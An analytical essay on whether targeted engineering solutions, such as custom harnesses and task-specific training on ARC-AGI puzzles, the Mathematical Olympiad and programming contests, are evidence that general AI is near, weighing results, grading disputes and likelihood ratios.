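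These estimates run from 50 to 54,500 person-years. At $500,000 a person-year, the highest would cost about $27 billion, which the largest technology companies could afford. The many-solutions view can therefore hold even under quite pessimistic cost assumptions, as long as every important task has some narrow solution. It is more sensitive to timing, because a general system that arrived in five years would take over most of the hardest 190 tasks before the engineers reached them.

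### Did the easiest tasks fall first?

Yudkowsky's main answer to Ngo is that the solved challenges are a biased sample. As their discussion continued, he argued that when AI does something earlier than people expected, AI may be advancing faster than they thought, or the task may have needed shallower thinking. The tasks AI solves first tend to be those that need only shallow thinking, so any list of early successes will contain many of them, whatever the remaining tasks are like. He pointed out that people had expected Go to require deep thought and machine learning to be good at driving. AI mastered Go, but the last 0.1% of driving conditions remained unsolved.

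A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the selection of tasks matters. Suppose that narrow systems could cheaply do 80% of important tasks if the many-solutions view is right and 20% if it is wrong. A forecaster picks one task at random and learns that somebody has solved it cheaply. The likelihood ratio is 4, which turns even odds into a probability of 80%. Suppose instead that engineers try 20 tasks and the forecaster hears only that at least one of them succeeded. That is nearly certain if the view is right and still 99% likely if it is wrong. The likelihood ratio is about 1.01, so the forecaster should barely update.

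People who hold the many-solutions view can reply that researchers did not choose Ngo's challenges for being easy. They chose chess and Go because these looked like some of the hardest things people do. This answers only part of the objection. Researchers also liked those games for their clear rules and scores, which made them easy to engineer for, and Ngo compiled his list after AI systems had met the challenges.

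A better reply is to fix the list of tasks in advance and count the failures too. Suppose engineers seriously attempted 20 listed tasks and solved 12 cheaply. If the tasks were independent, the same numbers would give a likelihood ratio of 256. If they solved 10, the ratio would be 1. Real tasks have much in common, so the true ratios would be less extreme, but such a count could at least provide evidence against the view.

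Ngo made one prediction in advance, that AI could do mathematics with shallow methods because mathematics is like Go, though it would need new techniques. Yudkowsky agreed that mathematics was probably shallower than science, and had already said he could accept that an AI might prove the Riemann hypothesis before any catastrophe. AI has since become very good at mathematics, but much of the progress has come from general language models, so it is poor evidence that narrow systems would have been enough.

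### Combining skills and handling new cases

Most jobs require people to combine skills and handle unforeseen situations. Critics quoted in *How Lumpy AI Services?* argue that many complex tasks don't divide easily into parts, and that combining modules to do something new may take a broad understanding of the world. One of them, Rohin Shah, adds that a single system trained on a whole task has usually eventually outperformed a structured one, as in computer vision and language processing. He expects a collection of services to come first, because it needs less computing power, and a single general agent to overtake it later at most tasks.

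Hanson replies with the economics of firms. A company tends to do work itself when the work needs close coordination with its central decisions or is hard to specify in a contract. Otherwise, smaller and more specialised suppliers tend to be more efficient. Hanson says most scholars today doubt that unregulated firms would grow as large as Marx and Engels expected, with a monopolist dominating each industry and the monopolists then merging into a few giant firms that ran almost everything. He expects very broad AI systems to need a lot of internal structure too.

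This works well for a job like the financial report, where somebody already knows the parts, but less well for a new problem, where the difficulty may be deciding how to divide it. In a human firm, the people who make that decision have general intelligence. Tomašev and colleagues would leave it to an orchestrating agent, or let agents borrow and buy skills from one another directly, and they suggest that a better orchestrator could turn a network into a patchwork AGI quite suddenly. But an orchestrator that could divide up any problem would need much of the ability the other agents lack, so the result might be better described as a general system with specialised tools.

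Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed science at greater length than any other case. Yudkowsky thought that scientific work combines some very shallow steps, many of medium depth and an occasional very deep one, and that it fails if any of these steps is missing. Inventing nanotechnology, for instance, would require new abstract concepts. AlphaFold had not supplied such concepts and could not have used them.

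Ngo found this fairly persuasive, but he expected people to find increasingly clever ways to do more with narrow systems. If they lacked simulations to train on, for example, they might train another narrow system to help produce them. Yudkowsky answered that a shortage of examples also makes it impossible to train the system that would generate more. His objection holds where experiments are slow and expensive, but not in fields where a computer can check its own answers.

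Ngo also asked where the limits of narrow AI would lie. He thought it would become better at research than the least able tenth of people, who also have general intelligence. It would then be a strange coincidence, he argued, if it stopped in the small gap between them and great scientists. Yudkowsky replied that the limit was probably below the whole human range. He could not absolutely rule out a scientist that thought 10,000 shallow thoughts a minute instead of one deep thought an hour. But if a system trained on shallow tasks started doing real science, he would suspect that its shallow skills had added up to deep ones. The later scientific work of general models therefore can't settle the disagreement, because Yudkowsky would count it as evidence of depth and Ngo would count it as part of the gradual trend he expected.

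### Leaving the hardest tasks to people

The hardest tasks may cost much more than those in the table. Driving is the best-known example. Cars that could handle nearly every situation were still not good enough to sell without a driver. Engineers have since worked through much of what remained, and driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, but this took well over a decade and many billions of dollars. If one task in a hundred is like driving, the many-solutions view may be right about most tasks and still badly wrong about when AI will be able to do the last ones.

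Defenders of this view can reply that nobody has to automate the last few tasks. Tomašev and colleagues allow for a hybrid patchwork in which people do narrow, specialised or physical jobs for a network of agents that sets its own objectives. Ngo similarly argued that people will fill in whatever AI can't yet do, and concluded that AI's effects on the world should grow fairly smoothly. A collection of targeted solutions that covered 99% of tasks could then be very powerful long before anyone automated the rest.

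Yudkowsky agreed that companies would combine people with narrow AI, but he expected much less to come of it. He thought they would take the easy profits, mostly in lightly regulated businesses, while the law kept them from changing housing or medicine much. His objection is about law and incentives, so even if he is right, cheap narrow solutions could exist for most tasks and go largely unused. A forecaster who watched only the economy could then underestimate AI's capabilities because the law had limited its use.

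## How much of a result belongs to the engineering

People who hold the low-evidence view give the engineers most of the credit when a targeted solution passes a milestone. Researchers can test that claim by changing the model, the harness or the task and measuring the score again. Such comparisons are unusually well documented for the ARC puzzles, which Chollet designed to measure how efficiently a system learns.

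### What an ARC puzzle asks

An ARC puzzle usually consists of about three worked examples and a test. Each example is a pair of grids of coloured squares, and the same unstated rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The rule might be to fill every closed shape with yellow, or to slide each block sideways until it hits a wall. For the test, the solver gets a new starting grid and has to produce the matching grid with every square correct. Each puzzle has its own rule, so solving one gives little direct help with the next. The rules rely on ideas that young children have, such as objects, counting and symmetry. Two people who tried the original private test puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

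Chollet published 800 puzzles in 2019 and kept others back. In 2024, he and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop launched ARC Prize to run competitions on the puzzles. ARC Prize uses three kinds of test set. Anyone can study the public set. ARC Prize doesn't publish the semi-private set, but it has to send those puzzles to AI companies' servers when it tests their models. It uses the private set for competition entries, which run without an internet connection.

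### Fifty per cent in six days

In June 2024 Greenblatt described his system in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*. It worked in five steps:

1. The software gave GPT-4o each grid as an image and in several text forms, because the model often misread the images.
2. The prompt included solved puzzles with detailed step-by-step reasoning. Greenblatt wrote one version for puzzles in which the grid changes size and another for the rest.
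3. GPT-4o wrote about 5,000 short Python programs for each puzzle, each an attempt to express the rule in code.
4. The software ran these programs on the worked examples and picked the 12 most promising. It showed GPT-4o what they had produced, and the model wrote about 3,000 corrected versions.
5. The software kept the programs that reproduced every worked example and submitted the answers on which most of them agreed.

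Sampling on this scale can solve a puzzle even when the model rarely writes a correct program, because the worked examples rule out most of the wrong ones. Suppose GPT-4o has a 1 in 2,000 chance of writing the right program for a puzzle. In 8,000 independent attempts, it has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. Greenblatt found that each doubling of the number of programs added about 3 percentage points to the score.

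After about six days of work, Greenblatt's system, which used GPT-4o, solved 50% of the puzzles he tried from the public test set. He compared this with an earlier record of 34%, but critics pointed out that the record was set on the private set, which was harder. By his own estimate, he had also used about 1,000 times as much computing power per puzzle as the team that held the record. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues later reported in *ARC Prize 2024* that his method scored 42% on the public set and 43% on the semi-private one, compared with 9% and 5% for GPT-4o without his software. Since the method did as well on unpublished puzzles, GPT-4o probably hadn't just memorised answers from the internet.

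### Dividing the credit

One critic concluded that the intelligence in the system was Greenblatt's, because he had chosen how to represent the grids, written long prompts about this one kind of puzzle and built the code that tested the programs. The critic saw the harness as the hard part and argued that a language model with so much added to it was no longer really a language model.

Greenblatt thought he and GPT-4o both deserved some credit. He expected a much weaker model, such as GPT-3, to score almost nothing in the same harness because it could barely write code. He compared his text versions of the grids to equipment that helps a blind person see a puzzle. He pointed out that hundreds or perhaps thousands of researcher-years had gone into GPT-4o, so his six days of work were unlikely to be the difficult part of the project.

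Chollet welcomed the result as an example of an approach he already favoured, in which a language model suggests programs and a search procedure tests them. He could therefore accept the score without accepting that language models adapt to new problems on their own. Greenblatt thought the result was awkward for people who say that these models never learn while running. If a good score on ARC requires learning on the spot, and the selection of programs didn't do all of it, then GPT-4o must have done some. A critic can reject this argument by denying either premise, for instance by saying that the model recalled memorised templates and the selection step found the one that fitted.

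The two sides measured contributions differently. On the semi-private set, removing the harness cuts the score from 43% to 5%, so the harness seems to account for 38 of the 43 points. If Greenblatt was right about weaker models, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-3 would cut the score to nearly zero, so the model seems to account for almost all 43. These contributions add up to far more than 43 because the score depends on having both the harness and the model, and there is no single correct way to divide the credit between them.

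A forecaster can learn more by asking how much of the engineering would work on a different task. Greenblatt's prompts and grid formats are useful only for ARC, but his general procedure of writing many programs, testing them and repairing the best would also work on other problems where a computer can check the answer. He didn't claim that his score showed progress towards general AI. He thought ARC was probably a poor measure of such progress, because careful engineering could raise the score a great deal without helping on more realistic tasks.

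Older results support him on this point. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues note that the entries to a 2020 competition together solved 49% of the private puzzles, mostly by brute-force search through combinations of simple operations. About half the puzzles could therefore be solved without a language model or much learning.

### From the original puzzles to ARC-AGI-2

The 2024 competition limited entrants to modest hardware, and the best score on the private set rose that year from 33% to 55.5%. Many of the leading teams used test-time training. They first trained a small model on many ARC-like puzzles. Then, for each new puzzle, they trained it further on that puzzle's worked examples and on rotated and recoloured copies of them. The model learned something new for each puzzle, but engineers had designed both stages of training for ARC.

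OpenAI's o3, a general language model trained to reason at length before answering, passed these scores in December 2024. A preview version got 75.7% on the semi-private set, and 87.5% when OpenAI ran it with 172 times as much computing power. Six months earlier, Chollet had doubted that a language model would reach 80% within a year, and had said that if one did, people should check whether its developers had trained it on huge numbers of similar puzzles. When he reported the o3 results, he called them a genuine breakthrough in adapting to new tasks. He also reported that OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the public training puzzles, and that nobody had tested a version without this training.

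In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of o3 that it told ARC Prize was smaller than the preview and had not trained on the ARC puzzles. ARC Prize measured its score at 53% at medium reasoning effort. We can't tell how much of the drop from the preview's scores came from the lack of puzzle training, because the models also differed in size and in how much computing power they used. But 53% is far above GPT-4o's 5%, so most of the improvement over GPT-4o didn't depend on training with the public puzzles.

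Scores fell when ARC Prize introduced ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of grid puzzles, in 2025. In May of that year, o3 scored 3.0%. By the end of the year, general models had improved enough for developers to build new harnesses around them. In ARC Prize's analysis of its 2025 competition, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% by itself, at 81 cents a puzzle. It scored 54%, at about $31 a puzzle, in a harness from the company Poetiq that made it criticise and revise its answers. The harness added 23 points to the same model's score and multiplied the cost by almost 40.

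In early 2026 Johan Land reached 72.9% on ARC-AGI-2 with a purpose-built harness that used existing models. Nine days later Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, a general model that spends extra computing power on reasoning, scored 84.6%, so anyone who had dismissed Land's result as engineering would soon have seen a general model surpass it. Google must have been developing its model well before Land's result, so it can't have learned the approach from his harness. The sequence suggests that general models were already close to solving these puzzles and that a harness could get there slightly earlier.

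However, Deep Think may have been less general on ARC than it looked. ARC Prize had noticed that an earlier version used the correct colours for the numbers in ARC grids, although the test prompt mentioned neither ARC nor its colours. It inferred that the model's training data contained plenty of ARC material. Google may not have intended this, since the public puzzles and many discussions of them are online, but training on that material would still have prepared the model for the test.

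### Games without instructions

ARC Prize designed ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, to make such preparation less useful. It replaces the grid puzzles with small turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to experiment to learn what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the score for each level is (human actions ÷ AI actions)², capped at 1. The human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. An AI that takes 100 actions where that person took 10 gets 1% for the level, so an AI that tries everything will score poorly.

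The best models scored below 1% at the launch. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 0.50%, in ARC Prize's revised paper from April. In a test that ARC Prize ran with Duke University, the same model scored 97.1% on one game with a harness built by hand for that game. With the same harness, it scored 0% on an unfamiliar game. This is a direct test of transfer, which Greenblatt's ARC score lacks.

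For that reason, ARC Prize excludes custom harnesses from its official results and runs every model in a simple "Standard" harness. Scores stayed very low at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% later that month.

OpenAI then looked into why its model had done so badly, and its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the trouble to the Standard harness. The harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. When the record of play grew too long, the harness also deleted the oldest part. OpenAI switched on two features that its own products use, one that keeps the reasoning and another, "compaction", that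 summarises old material. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

These settings are engineering, but they contain nothing about ARC. Chollet makes the same distinction in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He rules out any harness made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings that all customers can use, provided that testers report the settings and the cost. The headline's comparison is questionable, because Sol's 38.3% came from the public games and Opus 5's 30.2% came from the semi-private ones, which seem to be harder.

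ARC Prize went on to test OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, on the semi-private games in both ways. The "Provider Adapter" harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the results by how much reasoning the testers allowed:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
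| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better in the adapter with no reasoning than in the Standard harness with maximum reasoning. The harness mattered more than the reasoning setting, but the headline goes too far, because the adapter supplies memory and no knowledge of the games. With similar settings, Sol got only 38.3% on the public games, so the adapter can't explain Astra's score by itself. Even in the Standard harness, Astra's score was eight times Sol's.

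The no-reasoning row also complicates OpenAI's explanation. With reasoning switched off, there should be little hidden reasoning to keep, so much of the gain at that setting probably came from how the adapter handles a long record of play.

TNW also corrects a widespread comparison, which it had itself published, between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%. The first figure comes from the adapter and the second from the Standard harness. In the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. That is still a very large change in two months, and most of it must come from the model or its training.

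Other developers report similar effects from general software. Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit for building AI agents, raised Opus 5's score from the official 30.16% to 99.95%, according to its developers. The comparison is fair only if both runs used the same games. Elaborate harnesses don't always help. ARC Prize (2026) describes a prize-winning competition entry from the summer whose best run had all its extra machinery switched off. Its developer also found that scores on the public games poorly predicted official scores.

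By November the official scores were near or at 100%. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2, 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 100.00% for GPT-6.2. The list omits the harness, but its figure of 99.95% for GPT-6 matches the adapter result, so the later figures may come from adapters too.

Some people found GPT-6.2 Astra disappointing in ordinary use. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) relays complaints that it stopped long tasks to ask odd questions and repeated steps in loops. The model scored 53 on a coding index, the same as its predecessor. The blogger thezvi, in *AI #197*, considered it intelligent but less useful than before in many ways. This is weak evidence that ARC scores no longer track usefulness, because Astra's perfect score was only 0.05 points above GPT-6's 99.95%, and nobody should have expected so small an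 improvement to make the model much more useful.

Comparing models with similar scores on the older puzzles is more informative. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small got 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 got 83.9%. On the games in ARC-AGI-3, Inkling 2 Small got 2.55% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 got 72.44%. Differences in harness could explain part of the gap, but a forecaster who knew only the ARC-AGI-2 scores would have had no reason to expect such different results on the games.

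### Training aimed at the test

A developer can target a test through training even without a special harness, and outsiders usually can't tell. Opus 5's improvement on ARC-AGI-3 raised this suspicion. Anthropic developed the model after the test's format became public, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic could have trained it on similar games without using the actual ones. Anthropic hasn't explained the improvement, but ARC Prize attributes it to better reasoning.

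Results on Witness, Guanghan Ning's private benchmark of puzzle games, somewhat support the suspicion. Opus 5 scored 43.4, about level with Kimi K3 and Fable 5, and its lead over Opus 4.8 was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. Its output included the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before it made a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on data from the same genre, though his benchmark can't show what data Anthropic used.

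Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Florian Dorner and Moritz Hardt proposed a general correction for this problem in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024). They distinguish training on the test task from cheating, in which a developer trains a model on the actual test questions. Training a model on other school mathematics problems before a mathematics test isn't improper, but it gives the model an advantage over models without that preparation. Outsiders can't remove the preparation, so the proposed correction is to give every model the same further training on the task before comparing them.

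Researchers compared more than 50 openly available language models on the benchmarks MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). They estimated that models from after November 2023 scored about 7 percentage points higher on MMLU, and 15 to 20 points higher on GSM8K, than older models trained with the same amount of computing power. They then trained all the models on the same task-specific data. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and the newer models' advantage was no longer statistically significant.

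A further experiment with HellaSwag, a benchmark that asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, helps explain the result. The newer models were again ahead for their computing power when the researchers rewrote HellaSwag as multiple-choice questions in the style of MMLU, but not when they used its original form. Much of what had looked like better knowledge or reasoning was practice at answering multiple-choice questions.

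The paper also examines emergence, the seemingly sudden appearance of an ability once models reach a certain size. Small models score no better than chance on MMLU. After training on the task, models beat chance at much smaller sizes, and scores rose more smoothly with computing power. A forecaster who took the sudden rise as a sign that models had crossed a threshold of general ability would have been misled by differences in how much the models had trained on the task.

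The results support the low-evidence view only partly. Preparation explained why newer models did better than older ones trained with the same computing power, but models trained with more computing power still did better after all the models had the same preparation. A follow-up, *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Guanhua Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2025), applied the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. Model rankings were much more consistent across benchmarks after equal preparation than before it.

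No outsider can properly apply the correction to the leading ARC results, because companies don't let other people freely retrain their best models. A private test such as Witness is an easier substitute, as long as its format stays private. Giving every model the same harness is a different kind of correction, and it can mislead in the opposite direction. The Standard harness treated every model alike, but it took away memory that OpenAI had trained its models to use. Researchers can correct for unequal training by giving the unprepared models what they lack, and for unequal harnesses by letting each model use its normal software and excluding anything made for the test. Chollet now accepts roughly this policy on harnesses.

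### Harnesses that models build

For Greenblatt's system, a person had to find a good way to write down the grids. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra did the equivalent work itself. ARC Prize found that Astra's notes in the Standard harness used a compact notation it invented during play. The notes recorded where objects were, what the rules seemed to be and which moves came next. The harness let the model keep notes but didn't specify how to write them.

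ARC Prize also tested Astra in PRO-LONG, a more elaborate harness in which the model could write and run code. For each game, Astra built its own tools, such as programs that read the board, simulated the rules and searched for a plan. In a maze game with guards, it began with a program for finding routes, then wrote others for combat and for predicting the guards' patrols. It also wrote one to check its predictions against what happened in the game.

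These tools were narrow. The maze program would have been useless in most of the other games, just as the hand-made harness in the Duke test was useless on an unfamiliar game. But Astra could write new tools for a new game, and no engineer had to spend six days on them. Because the model wrote these game-specific tools itself, they are evidence that it is fairly general, even though they look like targeted engineering.

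People still did some of the engineering. They built PRO-LONG and gave Astra somewhere to run its code, and OpenAI may have trained Astra on similar games. ARC Prize treats the PRO-LONG results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, partly because the human players had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad. In the Provider Adapter, Astra couldn't run code of this kind, but at maximum effort it still used fewer actions than the typical successful human player on 96% of levels. Custom tools therefore helped Astra but weren't essential.

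Who built the harness can change the direction of an update. In the illustrative forecast above, a targeted pass had a probability of 30% if general AI was near and 25% if it was far off, a likelihood ratio of 1.2. Suppose the model would have built the harness in 50% of targeted passes in the Near case and 8% in the Far case. A pass with a model-built harness then has a probability of 15% in the Near case and 2% in the Far case, a ratio of 7.5, so seeing one raises the forecaster's probability of Near from 20% to 65%. A pass with an engineer-built harness has probabilities of 15% and 23%, a ratio of 0.65, so seeing one lowers the probability of Near from 20% to 14%.

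If models built the harnesses, most of the engineers' labour in the earlier estimates for automating American jobs would also be unnecessary, but the solutions would then all depend on one model.

How far this extends beyond games is uncertain. ARC-AGI-3 games respond immediately to each move, always follow the same rules and have a definite goal, so Astra could test its tools as it wrote them. ARC Prize cites these limits to explain why it doesn't regard Astra as general AI. If a model wrote its own harness for managing a client's affairs, a mistaken rule in the harness might go undetected for months.

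## Whether general systems follow targeted ones, and how soon

In early 2026, Johan Land's purpose-built harness led on ARC-AGI-2 for nine days before a general model beat it, but no general system is known to have repeated Deep Blue's victory in almost thirty years. A targeted solution is therefore not a reliable early sign of what general systems will soon do, and a forecaster learns little from a result like Deep Blue's beyond the one task.

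The illustrative forecaster raised the probability of Near from 20% to 23% after hearing of a targeted pass. Suppose a general model would match the pass within a year in 70% of Near cases and 20% of Far cases. If a general model matches it in that time, the probability rises to 51%, and if none does, it falls to 10%. If general models matched every targeted system within a year in both cases, a match would be no evidence of nearness, but the targeted pass would still be a good guide to next year's general models.

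### Formal proofs and proofs in prose

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is one of the best documented cases. Each year, pre-university students work on six problems, worth 7 points each, in two sessions of four and a half hours. They have to prove their answers, and a correct answer without a proof earns at most 1 point. Roughly the top 8% of contestants get gold medals.

Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) announced that two systems built for mathematics had solved four of that year's six problems. They earned 28 points, one short of gold. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem, and AlphaProof solved the other three. Both wrote their proofs in formal languages, which let a computer check every step. AlphaProof used a language called Lean:

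1. Experts translated the problem from English into Lean.
2. AlphaProof searched for steps that led to the required conclusion, and Lean checked them.
3. For the most difficult problems, AlphaProof also generated a huge number of variants of the problem, learned from its attempts to solve them, and returned to the original.
4. Experts translated the finished proof back into ordinary mathematical language.

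DeepMind trained AlphaProof with reinforcement learning on millions of problems that software had translated into Lean, according to *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*. Lean could check any attempt automatically, so the system could train without human graders. At the olympiad, it spent up to three days on a problem.

In July 2025, experimental language models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six new problems, scoring 35 points, the minimum for gold. Google used an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, a mode in which the model explores several lines of reasoning at once and combines them. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that the model worked from the official wording of the problems and wrote its proofs in prose within the students' time limit. The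 model did not use Lean, so it had to assess whether its arguments were complete without a formal checker.

Lean can verify a proof only if somebody has expressed the problem in Lean, and most work outside mathematics and software has no comparable checker. A model that can write a sound argument in prose might also do so on other subjects, but we can't infer from an olympiad score that it will.

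### Whether the 2025 models were general

When Alexander Wei, a researcher at OpenAI, announced the company's result, he credited general advances in reinforcement learning and in the use of extra computing power while a model is answering, rather than a narrow, task-specific method. But a model trained with a general method on a large collection of olympiad proofs would still be a targeted solution. OpenAI hasn't published the training data, which would show whether its model was targeted in this way.

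Google disclosed more about its model. The olympiad version of Gemini Deep Think was a general model with targeted training and a little task-specific help. The Express Tribune called Gemini Deep Think general-purpose, in contrast to the specialised systems of 2024, which is true of the underlying model. Luong and Lockhart explain that Google gave the olympiad version extra reinforcement learning on theorem-proving and problem-solving data. Google also provided a curated collection of good solutions to mathematics problems and added hints on approaching IMO problems to the model's instructions.

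Models that anyone could use did much worse. *MathArena* (2025) reports scores below 40% on the 2025 problems, from a project that tests models on new competitions before the questions can enter their training data. Even those scores involved some engineering, because the project had each model produce 32 solutions to a problem and pick a winner in a knockout tournament. A professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, claimed to have got gold-level results from one of these models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a harness and no further training. But a commenter on *a brief perspective from an imo coordinator* recalled that the prompts for such an attempt had included hints, such as to use induction on the first problem.

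The objection about training on proofs therefore has some force. In 2025, no general model clearly reached gold without special preparation. But a model trained to write proofs is still general if it also does everything else. The lag ends when the skill reaches a model that people also use for other work.

### Epoch AI's case against the 2025 gold

Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medals showed little about progress, whichever way the companies had trained their models. Epoch AI is a research group that studies trends in AI, and its argument rests on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team. The ratings for 2025 were unusually uneven:

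| Problem | Subject | Difficulty rating | Result for both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | Solved |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 | Solved |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | Solved |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | Solved |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | Solved |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | Not solved |

AlphaProof had solved a problem rated 40 the year before, and in May 2025 Google had announced that Deep Think had solved one rated 30 from the American national olympiad. Whether the model had improved slightly or substantially since May, it could be expected to solve the first five problems. It would probably fail on the sixth either way, since Chen rated it 50, a rating given to only two earlier problems since 2000. A score of five out of six was therefore about equally likely under modest and substantial improvement, which means the likelihood ratio was close to 1. The contest had no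 problems rated between 25 and 50, where the results might have differed.

The proofs also contained little that was new. Problem 1 concerns lines that cover a triangular array of points. A person can see that removing a line along one side leaves a smaller triangle of the same kind, but the models needed paragraphs of algebra to show this. Problem 3 gives a divisibility condition on a function. The models substituted prime numbers into it, as most people would, and this takes a solver a long way.

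Epoch AI's forecasts from before the contest complicate its case. It gave language models only a 5% chance of producing a creative solution or solving problem 3 or problem 6, which are usually the hardest. Both models then solved problem 3. Taken literally, the forecast made this a surprise that deserved a large update. But problem 3 was only moderately difficult that year, according to a rating by Chen rather than Epoch AI. Citing its difficulty would still look like changing the standard after the fact if Epoch AI hadn't warned in the forecast that the meaning of a medal would depend on the particular problems.

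The forecast discounted AlphaProof's best result in a similar way. On the problem rated 40, contestants had to prove something about a function, which people do by working out the function's abstract properties. AlphaProof instead applied the given condition over and over in a long case-by-case argument. Epoch AI thought this approach would be a dead end for most interesting mathematics. So the 2025 models may have missed the chance to match AlphaProof's highest rating, but it's unclear whether matching it would have shown an important ability.

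Epoch AI's argument concerns how difficult the problems were, but how the models solved them matters more to a forecaster interested in generality. With one submission per problem and no automatic checker, the models produced five proofs without a logical gap. Epoch AI accepts this as a real achievement in reliability, which could matter wherever experts can recognise good work but no program can verify it. A formal system from Harmonic also solved the same five problems, so by 2025 specialising in formal proofs no longer gave a higher score.

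### Full marks in 2026, and who gave them

Several systems solved all six problems the following year. The graders differed from one result to another:

| Year | System | Points out of 42 | Who graded the solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | 28 | Two mathematicians whom DeepMind asked to apply the IMO's rules |
| 2025 | Gemini Deep Think | 35 | IMO coordinators, who mark students' work |
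| 2025 | OpenAI's experimental model | 35 | Graders whom OpenAI arranged |
| 2026 | Huawei's Celia and Xiaohongshu's dots.note-3.0 | 42 each | IMO organisers, according to press reports and Xiaohongshu |
| 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 42 | Three AI models, with human experts marking a sample |
| 2026 | Four models that the investor Deedy Das tested | 42 each | AI agents based on Claude |

A dispute arose in 2025 over AI companies' claims that their IMO solutions had been officially graded. *a brief perspective from an imo coordinator* describes company representatives walking around the closing party with laptops and asking coordinators to mark solutions on the spot. Coordinators normally use confidential marking schemes, hear from the students' team leaders, and consult one another to keep marks consistent. *IMO 2025* (2025) calls claims of official grading "misrepresentations at best". The IMO's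 president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed Google's 35 points. But according to The Sizzle, he also said the IMO could not validate the companies' methods, including how much computing power they used and whether people had helped.

Forecasters have less reason to doubt the proofs than the label, since Google and OpenAI published their solutions and a reader who went through three of them believed that both companies' proofs were valid. How the companies produced the proofs remains unverified, and forecasters need to know that to judge how targeted the systems were.

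According to Xiaohongshu's account in HotNews.ro's *Premieră* (2026), companies in 2026 received the problems after the students had finished, had to submit by a deadline, and could not let people intervene. Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) reports that only the Huawei and Xiaohongshu results went through this process. Das's test of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI did not follow it.

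The most detailed account is of Opus 5. Anthropic gave it each problem with no tools or harness and asked for a rigorous proof. The model produced four solutions to each problem, and three AI models graded them using marking guides that another model had written and Anthropic had checked against published solutions. A solution counted only if all three graders accepted it, and all 24 did. Human experts chosen by Anthropic then gave full marks to the first solution to each problem. Two of the three AI graders were also Anthropic's own models, so this isn't an independent result. But Opus 5 is a commercial model that also repairs software, reads charts and searches the web, which makes it a much clearer case of a general system than either of the 2025 models, though Anthropic may have trained it on proofs too.

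The 2026 problems also partly filled the gap that Epoch AI had complained of. The gold cutoff fell from 35 points in 2025 to 29, which suggests that the paper as a whole was harder for students. GMA Network reports that only seven of the 666 contestants got full marks. Without difficulty ratings, we can't be sure that any of the problems was as hard as the one AlphaProof solved in 2024, but this time general models left no problem unsolved.

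### Hand-designed strategies in programming

At the olympiad, different teams built systems by different methods, so it is hard to tell which systems replaced which. Competitive programming offers a closer comparison. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) compares a general model, a targeted version of it and a later model.

The general model was o1, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length. The targeted version, o1-ioi, was for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. OpenAI gave it further reinforcement learning on difficult programming problems and then surrounded it with a procedure that people had designed:

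1. The software split each problem into the subtasks that earn separate points, and o1-ioi wrote 10,000 programs for each.
2. The model also wrote test inputs. The software ran the programs on 256 of them per subtask and grouped together the programs that gave identical outputs.
3. It ranked the groups by a learned scoring function and by how the programs did on the tests. The engineers had tuned the penalties on problems from earlier years.
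4. It submitted up to 50 programs per problem, the same limit that students have, taking the subtasks in rotation from the hardest.

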